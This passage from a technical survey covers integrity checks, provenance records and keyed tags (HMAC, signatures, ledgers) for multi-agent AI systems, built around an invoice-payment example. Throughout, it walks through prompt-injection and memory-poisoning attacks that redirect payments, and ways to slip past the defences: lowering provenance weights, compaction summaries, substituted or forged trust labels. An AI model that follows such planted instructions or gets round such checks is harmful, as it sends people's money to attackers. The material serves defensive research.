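Anyone who keeps the last value out of the adversary's reach can detect a changed result, a missing step, a different order or a complete replacement. In the tests, verification detected all 1,470 meaningful changes and flagged none of the 120 permitted edits to metadata that the seal doesn't cover. For deletion or replacement of the whole store, Syed and Silaghi counted only comparisons with a digest held outside it, because a replaced store can pass its own checks. Their sample code writes the seal to a separate database and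 blocks attempts to write it to the file it protects. Two files on the same machine provide little separation, and the operator still has to arrange independent storage and access control.

In the running example, the company could send its final digest to an outside auditor every evening. Anyone who later rewrote or removed records from earlier days could then be detected using the auditor's copy, but the current day's records could still be changed undetected until the evening.

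Language-model services often send an answer in chunks as the model writes it, and these answers can also be truncated. *AEX* links the chunks in a hash chain that starts from a digest of the request, so the same chunks in reply to another request give a different final value. The last chunk includes a signed statement of the final value. If that statement never arrives, the client reports the answer as truncated. The service can also sign checkpoints during the response, so the client can treat everything up to the last valid checkpoint as verified even if the rest is lost.

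### Declared and observed parents

For an ordinary program, the list of parents can be exact, because a programmer can read the code and see that a total depends on the prices and not on the delivery address. A programmer can't do this for a language model, because any part of its context may have influenced the output and there is no record of which parts did. A user can ask the planner which documents it used, but its answer is also model output and may be wrong.

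One option is to accept the sender's list of a message's origins. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026) describes a commercial protocol in which agents attach the content hashes of a message's parents and earlier ancestors. An agent that finds its own earlier message among the ancestors of a claim can recognise the claim as an echo and not count it as independent support. This depends on every agent in between passing the hashes on. If one of them rewords the claim and lists no parents, the echo looks like a new finding.

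Alternatively, the software around the model can record everything that enters the context. The model then can't alter the list, and text is omitted only if it reaches the context by a route the software doesn't monitor. But the list is nearly always too long. The planner's context contains text from an outside invoice every time it runs, so all of its orders have an untrusted document among their recorded origins, and a rule against paying on orders with untrusted origins would stop every payment.

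Ouyang and Hou tested how this over-labelling affects legitimate actions, using scripted bank transfers, emails, file operations and web requests in which trusted and untrusted text shared a context. A rule that refused any sensitive action in such a context completed none of 13 legitimate actions. A second rule was based on the source of each argument, so a trusted bill could supply the recipient of a transfer but a note from outside could not. Where an untrusted source had supplied an argument, the software replaced it with the trusted value if there was one. This completed nine of the 13 actions and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. The researchers decided in advance which sources counted as trusted for which argument, and a real deployment would need a way to assign those labels.

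### MemLineage

The second rule comes from MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's defence for agents that keep a memory between sessions. It is meant for attacks in which harmful text enters the memory only indirectly. An attacker might publish a web page that describes S71 as the usual account for supplier S17. In March the agent reads the page, summarises it and saves the summary under its own name. In April the user asks for something unrelated, the software retrieves the summary, and the model proposes a payment to S71. The agent did write the summary, so a check of its author would find nothing wrong.

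Each memory entry contains these fields, among others:

```
identifier, content, writer
digest of the source data, digest of the prompt at the time of writing
trust level: 0 trusted, 1 derived from trusted,
             2 derived from untrusted, 3 external
parents' identifiers, with a weight from 0 to 1 for each
time, random number, signature over all the other fields
```

The entry lists its parents by identifier, whereas the construction at the start of this section lists them by digest. The signature and the Merkle log therefore have to ensure that an identifier always refers to the same content.

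A weight *w*(*p*, *c*) estimates how much parent *p* influenced the new entry *c*. The software computes the trust level of *c* from the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

```
trust(c) = the largest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ
         = 0 if there are none
```

Higher levels are less safe, and an item takes the highest level among the parents whose weight is above τ. With τ = 0.3, a summary of an external page (level 3, weight 0.9) and the company's rules (level 0, weight 0.6) gets level 3. By induction, an untrusted label stays through any number of summaries, provided that every weight along the way is above τ.

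Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate searches the prompt for labelled memory entries that the action's arguments mention. If any of these entries is at level 2 or 3, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the model try again, or substitute a trusted value as described above.

In the main test, the system treated every retrieved entry as a full parent with weight 1. Ouyang and Hou scripted three attacks: a planted entry with an unregistered author, a planted entry under the agent's own name, and the attack by way of a summary. All three succeeded when there was no defence. MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures and the log without ancestry tracking stopped only the first. The harness is deterministic, so each result is a single yes or no, and the test mainly confirms that the code follows the rule.

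The trials with real models are more informative, though small. One model carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the 95% confidence interval for the MemLineage result reaches 16%. Ouyang and Hou also used six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with an agent set up to trust the output of its tools. The attack succeeded on all six tasks without a defence and on none with MemLineage. However, plain refusal let the agent finish only two of the six original tasks, and substituting trusted values raised this to four.

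The rule's weak point is its weights, because an entry counts as trusted if no parent exceeds the threshold. An attacker therefore gains by making a parent's influence look small. Ouyang and Hou tested this with τ = 0.3. An external parent with weight 0.5 led to a refusal, but one with weight 0.2 let the harmful action through. Long chains of summaries can also bring the weights below the threshold. If a second model estimates the weights, and its confidence starts at 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.7 at each further summary, the weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The untrusted label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. A threshold that looks safe after one summary can therefore be too high for a longer chain.

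MemLineage's default settings also failed when an entry omitted a parent. They fill in missing parents from the agent's most recent retrieval, but this doesn't help if no retrieval came just before the entry. They would presumably miss text that the agent retrieved earlier and still has in its context. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that rest on an entry without parents. This stopped the attack, but it also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user had directly saved an instruction to send an email.

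### Summaries and rewritten outputs

An agent's own software can erase provenance through a routine process called compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can take in, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. The original messages are each labelled as coming from the user or a tool, but the summary combines text from the user, documents and possibly an attacker in one passage.

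Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every case the software inserted the summary as a user message. This undermines defences such as Progent, which derives the agent's permissions from the user's latest request. In one experiment, the user gave the landlord's account number, the agent read an attacker's notice that stated a different account, and after compaction the user asked to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, but those that Progent derived from the summary allowed it in 290 of 320 cases (91%) with one model writing the permissions and in 59% with another.

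Better summaries would solve only part of this. Two recent models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. When the attacker wrote the account number as ordinary data, the summaries mostly repeated it without any warning. Fei and colleagues prove that some confusion is unavoidable for any system that sees only text and not who wrote it. Let *p_L* be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p_A* the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

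```
p_L - p_A <= TV(P_L, P_A)
```

where *P_L* and *P_A* are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The proof is short. The system's chance of accepting depends only on the text, and the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than TV between the two distributions. If the attacker imitates real notices perfectly, TV is zero, and the system accepts forged values exactly as often as real ones.

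Recording the summary's parents would keep its provenance correct but not very useful, because the summary descends from everything it replaced. Fei and colleagues instead preserve the user's messages word for word through compaction. Each message gets a number and a keyed tag when it arrives, and another tag covers the complete list. The agent still reads the summary, but Progent receives only the user's messages, or nothing if a check fails. In 40 attacked episodes, the attacker's action succeeded seven times without this protection and never with it when the agent read the summary.

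The completeness check guards against the truncation described earlier. Without it, the system accepted lists that left out a later message, such as a cancellation, in all 76 transcripts tested. The method cannot help when the user lets a document supply a value, as in "pay whatever account the notice gives", so someone then has to authenticate the document's source.

*AEX* deals with deliberate rewriting between a model service and its client, for example by a gateway that removes personal details or merges streamed chunks into one answer. The service signs a receipt for the digest of its original output. Each gateway that changes the output signs another receipt with the digests before and after the change. The client checks the signatures, checks that each receipt starts from the digest where the previous one ended, and compares the last digest with that of the answer it received. It doesn't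 need to see the earlier versions, which may contain details that a gateway removed. The client can learn which gateways changed the answer and in what order, but not whether the changes were faithful. If a gateway shortened "pay 120 dollars once the goods arrive" to "pay 120 dollars", every receipt would still be valid.

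## Keyed tags and signatures: what a valid tag shows about the sender

Anyone can hash M2, so a matching digest doesn't show who wrote it. A keyed tag narrows down who could have written it, because computing the tag requires a secret key. Cryptographers call this tag a message authentication code (MAC). A MAC scheme has three parts: a procedure that picks a random key *K*, a function that computes a tag *T* = MAC(*K*, *M*) for a message *M*, and a check that accepts or rejects the pair (*M*, *T*) under *K*. The check usually recomputes the tag and compares the two. In the running example, ordinary code next to the planner model tags each order, and the payment component checks the tag with the same key.

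### The forgery game

Cryptographers define a secure MAC by a game between a challenger, who holds the key, and an adversary.

1. The challenger picks a key at random and keeps it secret.
2. The adversary submits any messages it likes and receives the correct tag for each. It can choose each message after seeing the earlier tags.
3. The adversary outputs a message and a tag. It wins if the tag verifies and it never submitted that message in step 2.

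The scheme is secure if no adversary with feasible computing power wins with more than negligible probability. The winning message can be gibberish. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, call such a win an existential forgery and distinguish it from a universal forgery, the ability to tag any message. A scheme that prevents existential forgery also prevents universal forgery, which is harder to achieve.

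The assumption that the adversary can choose messages is fairly realistic for an AI system. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can influence the wording of the planner's order, and the tagging code then tags whatever the planner wrote.

Because of the rule in step 3, the adversary doesn't win by obtaining a tag on a harmful message in step 2 or by resending an old message with its old tag. A MAC can therefore be secure under this definition and still accept an order that an attacker tricked the planner into writing, or an order from March that is resent in April.

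### HMAC and why it hashes twice

HMAC, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti designed in 1996, builds a MAC from a hash function *H*:

```
HMAC(K, M) = H( (K0 XOR opad) || H( (K0 XOR ipad) || M ) )
```

The sign || joins two strings. *K0* is the key padded with zeros to fill one block of the hash function (64 bytes for SHA-256). HMAC first hashes any key longer than a block. The constant ipad is the byte 00110110 repeated to fill the block, and opad is the byte 01011100 repeated the same way. HMAC puts one variant of the key before the message and hashes them together, then puts another variant before the result and hashes again.

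A simpler design, H(*K* || *M*), fails with SHA-256. This function reads its input block by block and updates a 256-bit internal state after each block. At the end it adds padding that encodes the input's length, processes that too, and outputs the state. Anyone who has the digest can therefore load it as the state and continue hashing. Suppose that the planner writes orders in the format of a web form:

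```
original:  amount=120&supplier=S17
tag:       H(K || original)

forged:    amount=120&supplier=S17[padding]&supplier=S71
tag:       continue from the original tag with "&supplier=S71"
```

The relay needs the key's length, or a correct guess at it, to reproduce the padding, but it doesn't need the key. If the payment component's parser keeps the last value of a repeated field, the component pays S71. HMAC prevents this attack, called length extension, because the relay receives only the outer digest and would need the inner one to continue the hash. The SHA-3 functions aren't vulnerable because their output reveals only part of a much larger internal state.

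If the key instead comes at the end, as in H(*M* || *K*), two messages that bring the hash function to the same internal state have the same tag under every key. An attacker can therefore search for such a pair without contacting a key holder.

The security proof for HMAC with functions like SHA-256 assumes that the compression function, the step that updates the state, is a pseudorandom function (PRF), meaning that nobody without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from random values. According to Sönmez Turan and Brandão, HMAC-SHA-256 is then itself a PRF against attackers who make fewer than about 2^128 computations. A PRF is a secure MAC because an adversary who could guess the tag on a new message more often than a random string could also tell the function from a random one. The proof doesn't assume collision resistance, which helps explain why researchers found no practical forgeries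 against HMAC with the old function MD5 even after they could easily produce MD5 collisions. The proof doesn't directly cover HMAC with SHA-3, although the draft permits that combination.

NIST plans to replace the current US specification of HMAC, *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008), also called FIPS 198-1. NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of FIPS 198-1, Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2025) gives two reasons: HMAC is a scheme built from a hash function and not itself a basic primitive, and the standard lacks the block sizes for SHA-3. The intended replacement is SP 800-224, a draft by Sönmez Turan and Brandão. NIST's *News & Updates* announced no final version between late June and 4 November 2026, so developers still have to work from the 2008 standard and a draft.

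### Guessing a tag

An attacker can always guess. If a tag has λ bits and the attacker tries *N* different tags, one of them is right with probability *N*/2^λ. At 1,000 attempts a second, this gives:

| Time spent guessing | 32-bit tag | 128-bit tag |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 in 1,193 | 1 in 9 × 10^31 |
| One day | 1 in 50 | 1 in 4 × 10^30 |
| Until every tag has been tried | 50 days | 10^28 years |

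Only a key holder can tell whether a guess is right, so the attacker has to send every guess to the payment component. Short tags are therefore tolerable if the receiver limits failed checks. The draft specification allows HMAC tags as short as 32 bits, calls for a careful risk analysis below 64, and requires anyone who shortens tags to stop using a key after a set number of failed checks. In its example, 64-bit tags and an acceptable forgery probability of 2^-40 allow 2^24 failures, or about 17 million. At 1,000 attempts a second, an attacker reaches that limit in under five hours. The attacker very probably won't have forged a tag, but the company has to replace the key. Messages between AI components are usually much longer than their tags, so there is little reason to accept this nuisance to save a few bytes.

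A long tag doesn't make up for a weak key. With one valid message and its tag, an attacker can try candidate keys on their own hardware, where the receiver can't count failed attempts. There are about 209 billion possible keys of eight random lower-case letters, and a modern graphics card can try them all in minutes. The draft requires keys of at least 128 bits from a proper random generator.

The time taken to compare tags can also leak information about the correct tag. If the payment component compares tags byte by byte and stops at the first difference, a correct first byte makes the rejection slightly slower. An attacker who can measure this finds each byte in at most 256 tries, so a 16-byte tag takes at most 4,096 tries, plus repetitions to average out noise. Careful implementations therefore take the same time wherever the tags differ.

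### From a valid tag to a payment

Suppose that the tag on M2 verifies. Several more steps lie between that fact and a transfer of money. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, provide a compact notation for them. A principal is anything to which the system can attribute a statement, such as a person, a machine or a key. The logic uses three relations:

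- *A* says *s*: the system attributes the statement *s* to *A*.
- *A* speaks for *B*: whenever *A* says *s*, *B* says *s* too.
- *A* controls *s*: if *A* says *s*, then *s*. This is how the logic expresses trust in *A* about *s*.

With these, the payment component's reasoning becomes:

```
K says "pay S17 120 dollars"              the tag verifies
K speaks for the planner                  only the planner holds K
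so the planner says "pay S17 120 dollars"
the planner controls "pay S17 120 dollars"    company rule
so pay S17 120 dollars
```

The cryptography supports only the top line, and only if the MAC is sound, the key is secret and the verifier has no bugs. A verifier that accepts messages with no tag would remove that support. The top line also has no date. Abadi and colleagues leave timestamps and lifetimes out of their logic, and state that it does not explain how anyone comes to believe that a message is recent. "K says pay" can therefore still be derived from the March order at any later date.

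Whether a valid tag under *K* shows that a message came from the planner depends on how people created, copied and stored the key. If an administrator cloned the planner's configuration to set up a test system, both components now hold *K*, and tags on test orders also verify. The payment component cannot detect the second copy from the message. With a MAC, the payment component also holds *K*, so attributing a tag to the planner requires assuming that only these two components hold the key and that the payment component did not make the tag itself.

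The conclusion that "the planner says" something is weaker than it sounds. According to *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992), "says" means only that the receiver "can proceed as though" the principal made the statement. In an AI system, the principal behind the key is usually the tagging code, which will tag any order that reaches it from the model's side.

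Agents often report what someone else said, and a tag on the report doesn't authenticate the original statement. If M2 contains the words "the finance manager approved this", a valid tag supports only the claim that the planner says the manager approved it. Lampson and colleagues call this quoting and warn that the quoting principal "could be mistaken or lying". To attribute the approval to the manager, the payment component needs the manager's own tag or signature, or an earlier statement from the manager that lets the planner speak on their behalf. The company could also require both the planner and the manager to authorize large payments, such as those over 1,000 dollars.

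"Controls" is the premise that companies are most likely to grant too widely, and the logic does not test it. If the company accepts that the planner controls the statement "the goods arrived", the payment component will treat the goods as delivered whenever a valid message from the planner includes those words. A safer rule lets the planner control which approved invoices go out for payment today and leaves statements about deliveries to the warehouse system, although those statements can also be wrong.

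### One key, 45 keys or ten key pairs

Suppose that the company's system grows to ten components, and a developer gives them all the same key because that is simplest. Every message now has a tag, but the premise that only the planner holds *K* is false. Lampson and colleagues describe a shared key as speaking for the set of principals that know it. A valid tag on M2 therefore shows only that one of the ten components made the tag. The tag covers the sender field, but any of the ten can write "planner" there and compute a correct tag. The component that reads invoices from strangers can therefore order payments in the planner's name.

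The company has two usual ways to separate the components. It can give every two components a shared key, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys for *n* components, or 45 for ten. Or it can give each component its own key pair for signatures. The forgery game for signatures differs from the one for MACs mainly in that the adversary also gets the public key.

| | One group key | 45 pairwise keys | Ten signature key pairs |
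|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets each component stores | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| What a valid tag or signature shows the receiver | One of the ten made it | The other holder made it | The holder of the private key made it |
| Attachments on a message to all nine others | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Extra keys for an eleventh component | 0 | 10 | 1 pair |
| Can the receiver convince a third party? | No | No | Yes |

The signature column depends on a correct list of which public key belongs to which component. The list isn't secret, but an adversary who can edit it can enter their own key under the planner's name.

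Speed used to be the main argument for shared keys. Lampson and colleagues estimated in 1992 that encryption with shared keys was about 1,000 to 5,000 times faster than with public keys. The ratio is still large, but a modern processor makes or checks a common signature in well under a millisecond, which hardly matters when a language model takes seconds to answer. A better argument for MACs is that a large quantum computer would break the most common signature schemes but do little damage to HMAC with a long key. Replacement signature schemes exist, and NIST published a report on the transition to them on 27 October 2026.

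For a system of ten components, pairwise keys are manageable, but signatures are simpler. A single group key is defensible only if the receiver doesn't need to identify which component sent a message, for example if the tag only needs to keep outsiders from adding entries to a shared log.

### Convincing a third party

Suppose an outside firm runs the planner and denies having sent M2. The company shows an auditor the order, the tag and the key. The auditor can confirm that they match, but the payment component holds the same key and could have written and tagged the order itself. The tag was good evidence for the payment component because it could rule itself out as the sender, which the auditor can't do. Sönmez Turan and Brandão make the general point that the assurance from a MAC does not transfer to third parties.

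The payment component can pass a signature on as evidence, because it can check the signature but could not have made it. Lampson and colleagues observe that someone who receives a forwarded message in a public-key system has the same assurance about its source as the first receiver had. A component can also sign a message before anyone knows who will read it, which is useful for logs and shared memory. A signature alone does not guarantee non-repudiation. The auditor needs evidence that the public key belonged to the planner on the date of the order, and the outside firm can claim that someone had stolen its private key. The outcome of such disputes depends as much on agreements about who registers keys, and how quickly the owner must report a lost one, as on the mathematics.

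Shared keys can provide some of the properties of signatures if trusted components are added. Lampson and colleagues describe a relay that shares a key with every participant. The relay opens a message under the sender's key and passes it on under the receiver's, with a label identifying the key that originally protected it. Everyone then depends on the relay being online and trustworthy, and a break-in there compromises the existing shared keys. Alternatively, the receiver's copy of the key can be kept in a sealed hardware module that checks tags but does not generate them. An auditor who trusts the module can then rule out the receiver as the source of a tag.

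### Replay, reflection and substitution

A hostile queue without the key can't forge a new order, but it can replay genuine messages or substitute one for another. Suppose the payment component sends a supplier register the queries "Is S17 approved?" and "Is S71 approved?", and receives the tagged answers "yes" and "no". If the tags cover only those words, the queue can swap the answers.

Reflection means returning a message to its sender. Suppose the planner and the payment component share one key, and every evening each sends the other its total for the company's payments that day. The queue discards the payment component's message and sends the planner back its own. The tag verifies and the totals match, so the planner concludes that the accounts are in order.

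The remedy is to put the context of the message under the tag:

```
sender:    planner
receiver:  payment-live
session:   april-run
purpose:   payment order
sequence:  318
time:      2026-04-07 10:15 UTC
body:      pay 120 dollars to supplier S17
tag:       HMAC(K, canonical encoding of all the fields above)
```

Each field prevents a particular misuse, provided that the receiver actually checks it:

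| Field | What the queue could do without it |
|---|---|
| Sender | Return the planner's own message to it as a reply |
| Receiver | Deliver an order for the test system to the live one |
| Session or request identifier | Use the answer to one question for another |
| Purpose | Present a draft or an example as a real order |
| Sequence number or nonce | Deliver the same order twice |
| Time | Hold an order back and deliver it months later |

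The sequence number also solves the earlier problem of two identical monthly payments. The March and April orders have different numbers, so the payment component can pay both and still refuse a second copy of either.

A nonce, a value that the sender uses only once, also lets the receiver detect repeated messages. With sequence numbers, the payment component stores only the last number from each sender, and a gap shows that an order is missing. But if the queue delivers messages out of order, a strict receiver rejects the late ones. Random nonces work in any order, but the receiver has to store every one it has seen. A time limit keeps that list short, because the receiver can delete a nonce once its message is too old to pass the time check. If the receiver loses a nonce sooner, for example in a restart, it will accept a repeat of that message.

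Stored data can also be out of date and still pass a tag check, as the older model file did in Dhekne's tests. Suppose version 3 of a memory row gives an account number for supplier S17, and version 4 replaces that number after the supplier reports fraud. If an adversary copies version 3 back into the store, its digest and tag both verify. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, a proposal for AI systems with a managed memory, specify rows whose history only moves forward. Deleting a row leaves a marker, and restoring old content creates a new version. Their design also rechecks the current row, but this exposes the copied row only if the current version number comes from somewhere the adversary can't also roll back. Zou and Donz prove properties of the design under stated assumptions, but report no implementation that meets the full specification.

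The MCP defence in Maloyan (2026), *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, handles these functions separately. An HMAC protects each tool call and adds under 0.1 milliseconds, a table lists what the session may do, and another mechanism protects against replay. Together with other defences, these mechanisms reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% on a benchmark of 847 scenarios. These figures don't measure how much of the reduction came from the HMAC.

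### Per-message tags in aiAuthZ

Kodathala (2026), in *AIAUTHZ*, describes a gateway that puts most of these pieces together. It runs on a separate machine from the AI agent and decides whether each of the agent's tool calls may go ahead. Every user shares a secret key with the gateway. When a user writes to the agent, their software computes an HMAC-SHA256 tag over a canonical encoding of five fields: the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a SHA-256 digest of the message, a random nonce and the time. The gateway then makes three checks:

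1. The time must lie within a window, by default 300 seconds.
2. The tag must match, in a comparison that takes constant time.
3. The nonce must be new. The gateway looks it up and records it in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass.

The gateway sensibly records a nonce only after verifying the tag, so a stranger can't fill the list with junk. If several gateway processes run side by side, they have to share the list, or each will accept the same message once. Kodathala warns that an operator who overlooks this would have a system that accepts replays while appearing to reject them.

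The five fields do not include a receiver or a purpose. This matters little while each user's key works at only one gateway. If a company copied the keys to a test gateway with its own list of nonces, the live gateway could also accept a message meant for the test gateway.

The tag covers the user's message, but the dangerous event is a tool call that the model writes afterwards. The gateway connects the two by tying each session to the user who sent its earliest verified message. Every tool call must then include the identifier of the latest verified message, which expires after a limited time. The gateway looks up that user's role and checks the call against rules on tools, file paths, web addresses and recipients. In one live test, a user who wasn't the owner sent a correctly tagged message. The gateway verified that the user had sent it ("say" in the notation above) but refused the shell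 command that followed, because the user's role didn't permit that command ("control").

Kodathala's largest experiment, with 15 language models, always treats the caller as a non-owner, so it tests the rules, not the tags. A smaller comparison, using nine cases from a study in which researchers attacked live agents, better separates the effect of the tags from that of the rules. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version with rules on arguments but no per-message identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner may legitimately use, so a rule that ignores identity has to permit the tool for both or for neither. Nine cases are few, and Kodathala wrote both versions, but the explanation for the difference is convincing.

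The gateway holds every user's key, so it could produce a valid tag for a message that no user sent. Kodathala acknowledges that the records therefore prove authenticity to the operator but not to an outsider who doesn't trust the operator, and suggests signatures where that matters. Kodathala cites speed as the reason for choosing HMAC, but the model calls in these tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so users would be unlikely to notice the extra time for a signature.

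Another test used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. Under attack, two models made seven tool calls in the attacker's favour, including payments and password changes, and the gateway blocked all seven. The tags did not help, because the user's message was authentic and the harmful calls came from the same session. Kodathala points out that the gateway blocked the calls using a list of known payees, and that any system with the same list would have blocked them too. In the runs without an attack, the list also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced both models' task completion rate from 100% to 80%.

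## Why none of the three can stand in for another

A developer might reasonably want to avoid attaching an integrity check, a provenance digest and a keyed tag to every message. Two arguments for using fewer hold in some settings but not in others. The first is that a keyed tag already detects changes and identifies the sender, so the other two are redundant. The second is that tags are unnecessary once a trusted ledger records where every message came from. An experiment from October 2026 helps to show where each argument fails.

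### Relying on the tag alone

The tag-only argument is mostly right for a single message between two components that share a key. Smart notes in the textbook *Cryptography* that a keyed tag removes the need to protect a separate hash value. If the tag on M2 verifies, the payment component gains nothing from a SHA-256 digest that came through the same queue.

A plain digest is useful as a name for a message. Anyone who has the message can recompute its digest, but only key holders can recompute its tag, and the tag is different under every key. A provenance record that many components read therefore needs digests, or some other shared identifiers, to refer to its parents.

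Digests can also let one signature cover many messages. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a staff member signs only the start of a list of instructions, and each instruction commits to the next by its hash. Without those hashes, an attacker could reorder or replace the later instructions without invalidating the signature. The system also compares each tool call with the current instruction, because a hijacked agent could otherwise propose a different call.

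The case for using keyed tags alone is weakest on where text came from. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025), a security framework for AI agents, attaches a hash to each prompt and describes it as providing integrity, authenticity and attribution. In one of its examples, an assistant processes an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Even a properly keyed tag on that prompt would verify, because the assistant received exactly the text that the attacker put in the invoice. *A2AS* uses the hash in this example only for later audits, and suggests other controls against the attack, such as having a person confirm bank accounts.

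Ouyang and Hou's tests of MemLineage show the same weakness. In one, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. A version with signatures but no ancestry tracking stored the summary as trusted, with no parents, and let the agent send an email that the full system blocked. On six AgentDojo banking cases, which paired three user tasks with two attacks, the signature-only version did no better than no defence. The attack succeeded in all six cases when the agent was set up to trust its tools' output, and in one of six with the default setup.

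Separate tags also don't show when a whole record is missing, because the tags on the remaining records stay valid. Chaining the tags, as in the memory log of Wu and colleagues, makes a missing middle record detectable. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests on chained ten-entry logs in which the check detected all 500 changes, including 100 deletions of a middle entry and 100 swaps of the first two entries.

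A defender of the tag-only argument could therefore propose a single tag that covers the message, its parents and a label for how far to trust the message. The October experiment tested a system that does this.

### Relying on the ledger alone

Suppose the company runs a trusted service that sees every message and records in a ledger what went into it. The payment component looks up M2 and finds that the invoice, M1 and the payment rules went into it. The queue can't edit the ledger, so a tag on M2 seems to add nothing.

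This works only if the payment component can reach the ledger and trust the reply. Inside one company, it probably can, although the connection to the ledger is likely to use TLS, which relies on keyed tags. A bank that receives the order from outside may have no access to the ledger. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks the protection of agent records in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only signed records let a third party verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

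### Decode-time provenance binding

In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) built a defence called decode-time provenance binding and then removed its parts one at a time. The attacks begin with an email containing a hostile instruction, which enters the system when a tool decodes part of the email. Agents pass the decoded text to one another, and it can end up in a call to a tool that exports secrets.

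In the defended system, all tool calls and all messages between agents pass through a mediating layer. This is ordinary code with a secret key that the agents never see. It uses two lists, one of decoding tools, whose output counts as untrusted, and one of critical tools, such as those that send email, export secrets or make payments. Whenever a tool returns a result, the layer creates a record:

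```
result:   what the tool returned
tool:     the tool's name
label:    trusted or untrusted
origin:   "decode" or "tool", with the tool's name
inputs:   identifiers of the records the tool used
tag:      HMAC(k, canonical encoding of the fields above)
```

It does so in four steps:

1. The layer works out the inputs. Agents refer to earlier results by identifiers that the layer issued, so the layer can look these up in its own records.
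2. It labels the result untrusted if the tool is on the decoding list or if any input is untrusted, and trusted otherwise.
3. It computes the tag and stores the record in its ledger.
4. If the result is untrusted, the layer adds its identifier to a list of untrusted material that has entered the agent's context.

When an agent proposes a critical call, the layer rebuilds the ancestry before anything happens:

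1. It finds the records behind the call's arguments, then the inputs of those records, and so on back to the beginning.
2. It recomputes every tag. It blocks the call if a tag is wrong, an input is missing from the ledger or any record is untrusted.
3. It blocks the call if the agent's context contains untrusted material, unless someone with authority has cleared that item.

The last check is necessary because an instruction can influence an agent without appearing among the arguments. Suppose a decoded email contains an instruction to send supplier S17's money to S71. The planner could order the payment and cite only the company's payment rules, which have a clean ancestry. But the layer blocks the payment because it recorded the email when the email entered the planner's context. If the planner passes a message to another agent through the layer, the layer adds the email to that agent's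 list too.

### Attack success and the substitution test

Yocam and colleagues compared five configurations on 24 attack cases:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| Keyword scanner | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
| Pattern-matching parser | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
| Origin tracker without tags | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| Full defence | 0 of 24 | 0% |

The scanner and the parser inspected the decoded text, but most of the attacks evaded them. The origin tracker labelled decoded text as untrusted. It didn't tag its labels and accepted any label the agents presented, yet it did as well as the full defence, so these 24 cases give no reason to add tags.

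Both zeros follow almost directly from the rule. Every attack came through a tool on the decoding list, and the rule blocks critical calls that depend on such tools, whatever the text contains. When the researchers sent an attack through a decoder missing from the list, it succeeded. Adding a harmless tool to the list caused the layer to block a legitimate call.

In the substitution test, a compromised orchestrator held a genuine trusted label from a tool that had read a configuration file, and attached it to a call to export secrets. The instruction to make the call came from decoded text, which the orchestrator left out. A verifier that relied on the label supplied by the agent allowed the call, because the label was trusted and its tag was valid. The layer blocked the call because its own ledger showed the decoded text. When the context contained no decoded text, the layer allowed a legitimate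 critical call.

### Removing one part at a time

The ablation, a test that disables parts of a system in turn, used three attacks. The ordinary attack and the substitution just described both took place inside the domain that the layer controls. In the third attack, an untrusted relay forged a trusted label and carried it to a verifier that was in another domain and had no access to the ledger.

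| Configuration | Ordinary attack | Substituted label | Forged label across a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without untrusted labels on decoded text | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Without the HMAC | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Without the ledger | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Without the check before critical calls | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

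The layer can block something only if it has untrusted labels to identify what to block and a check at which to block it. The HMAC and ledger results address the two arguments.

Without the HMAC, the ledger still blocked both attacks inside its own domain, so the argument for using only a ledger is correct there. It fails once a label crosses the relay, because the remote verifier can't distinguish a forged label from a real one. Without the ledger, the HMAC exposed the forgery, but a genuine label from an unrelated tool got through. Using one tag to cover the result, its label and its inputs didn't help, because the agent still chose which record to present.

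The table omits one important combination, a substituted label sent to the remote verifier. That verifier has the tag but not the ledger, so a compromised agent could presumably deceive it with a genuine label from an unrelated tool, even under the full defence. The tagged fields also don't include a time or receiver, so an old label would still pass the remote verifier's check. The verifier would need access to the ledger, or a fresh tagged statement from the layer about everything that entered the agent's context. It would also need a way to check labels without holding the HMAC key, such as a public-key signature.

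Speed isn't a good reason to drop either part. Creating and checking a tag took about 17 microseconds in total, compared with 11 milliseconds for a decoding call. The full check before a critical call took 0.07 milliseconds with an ancestry 10 records deep and 6.6 milliseconds with one 1,000 deep.

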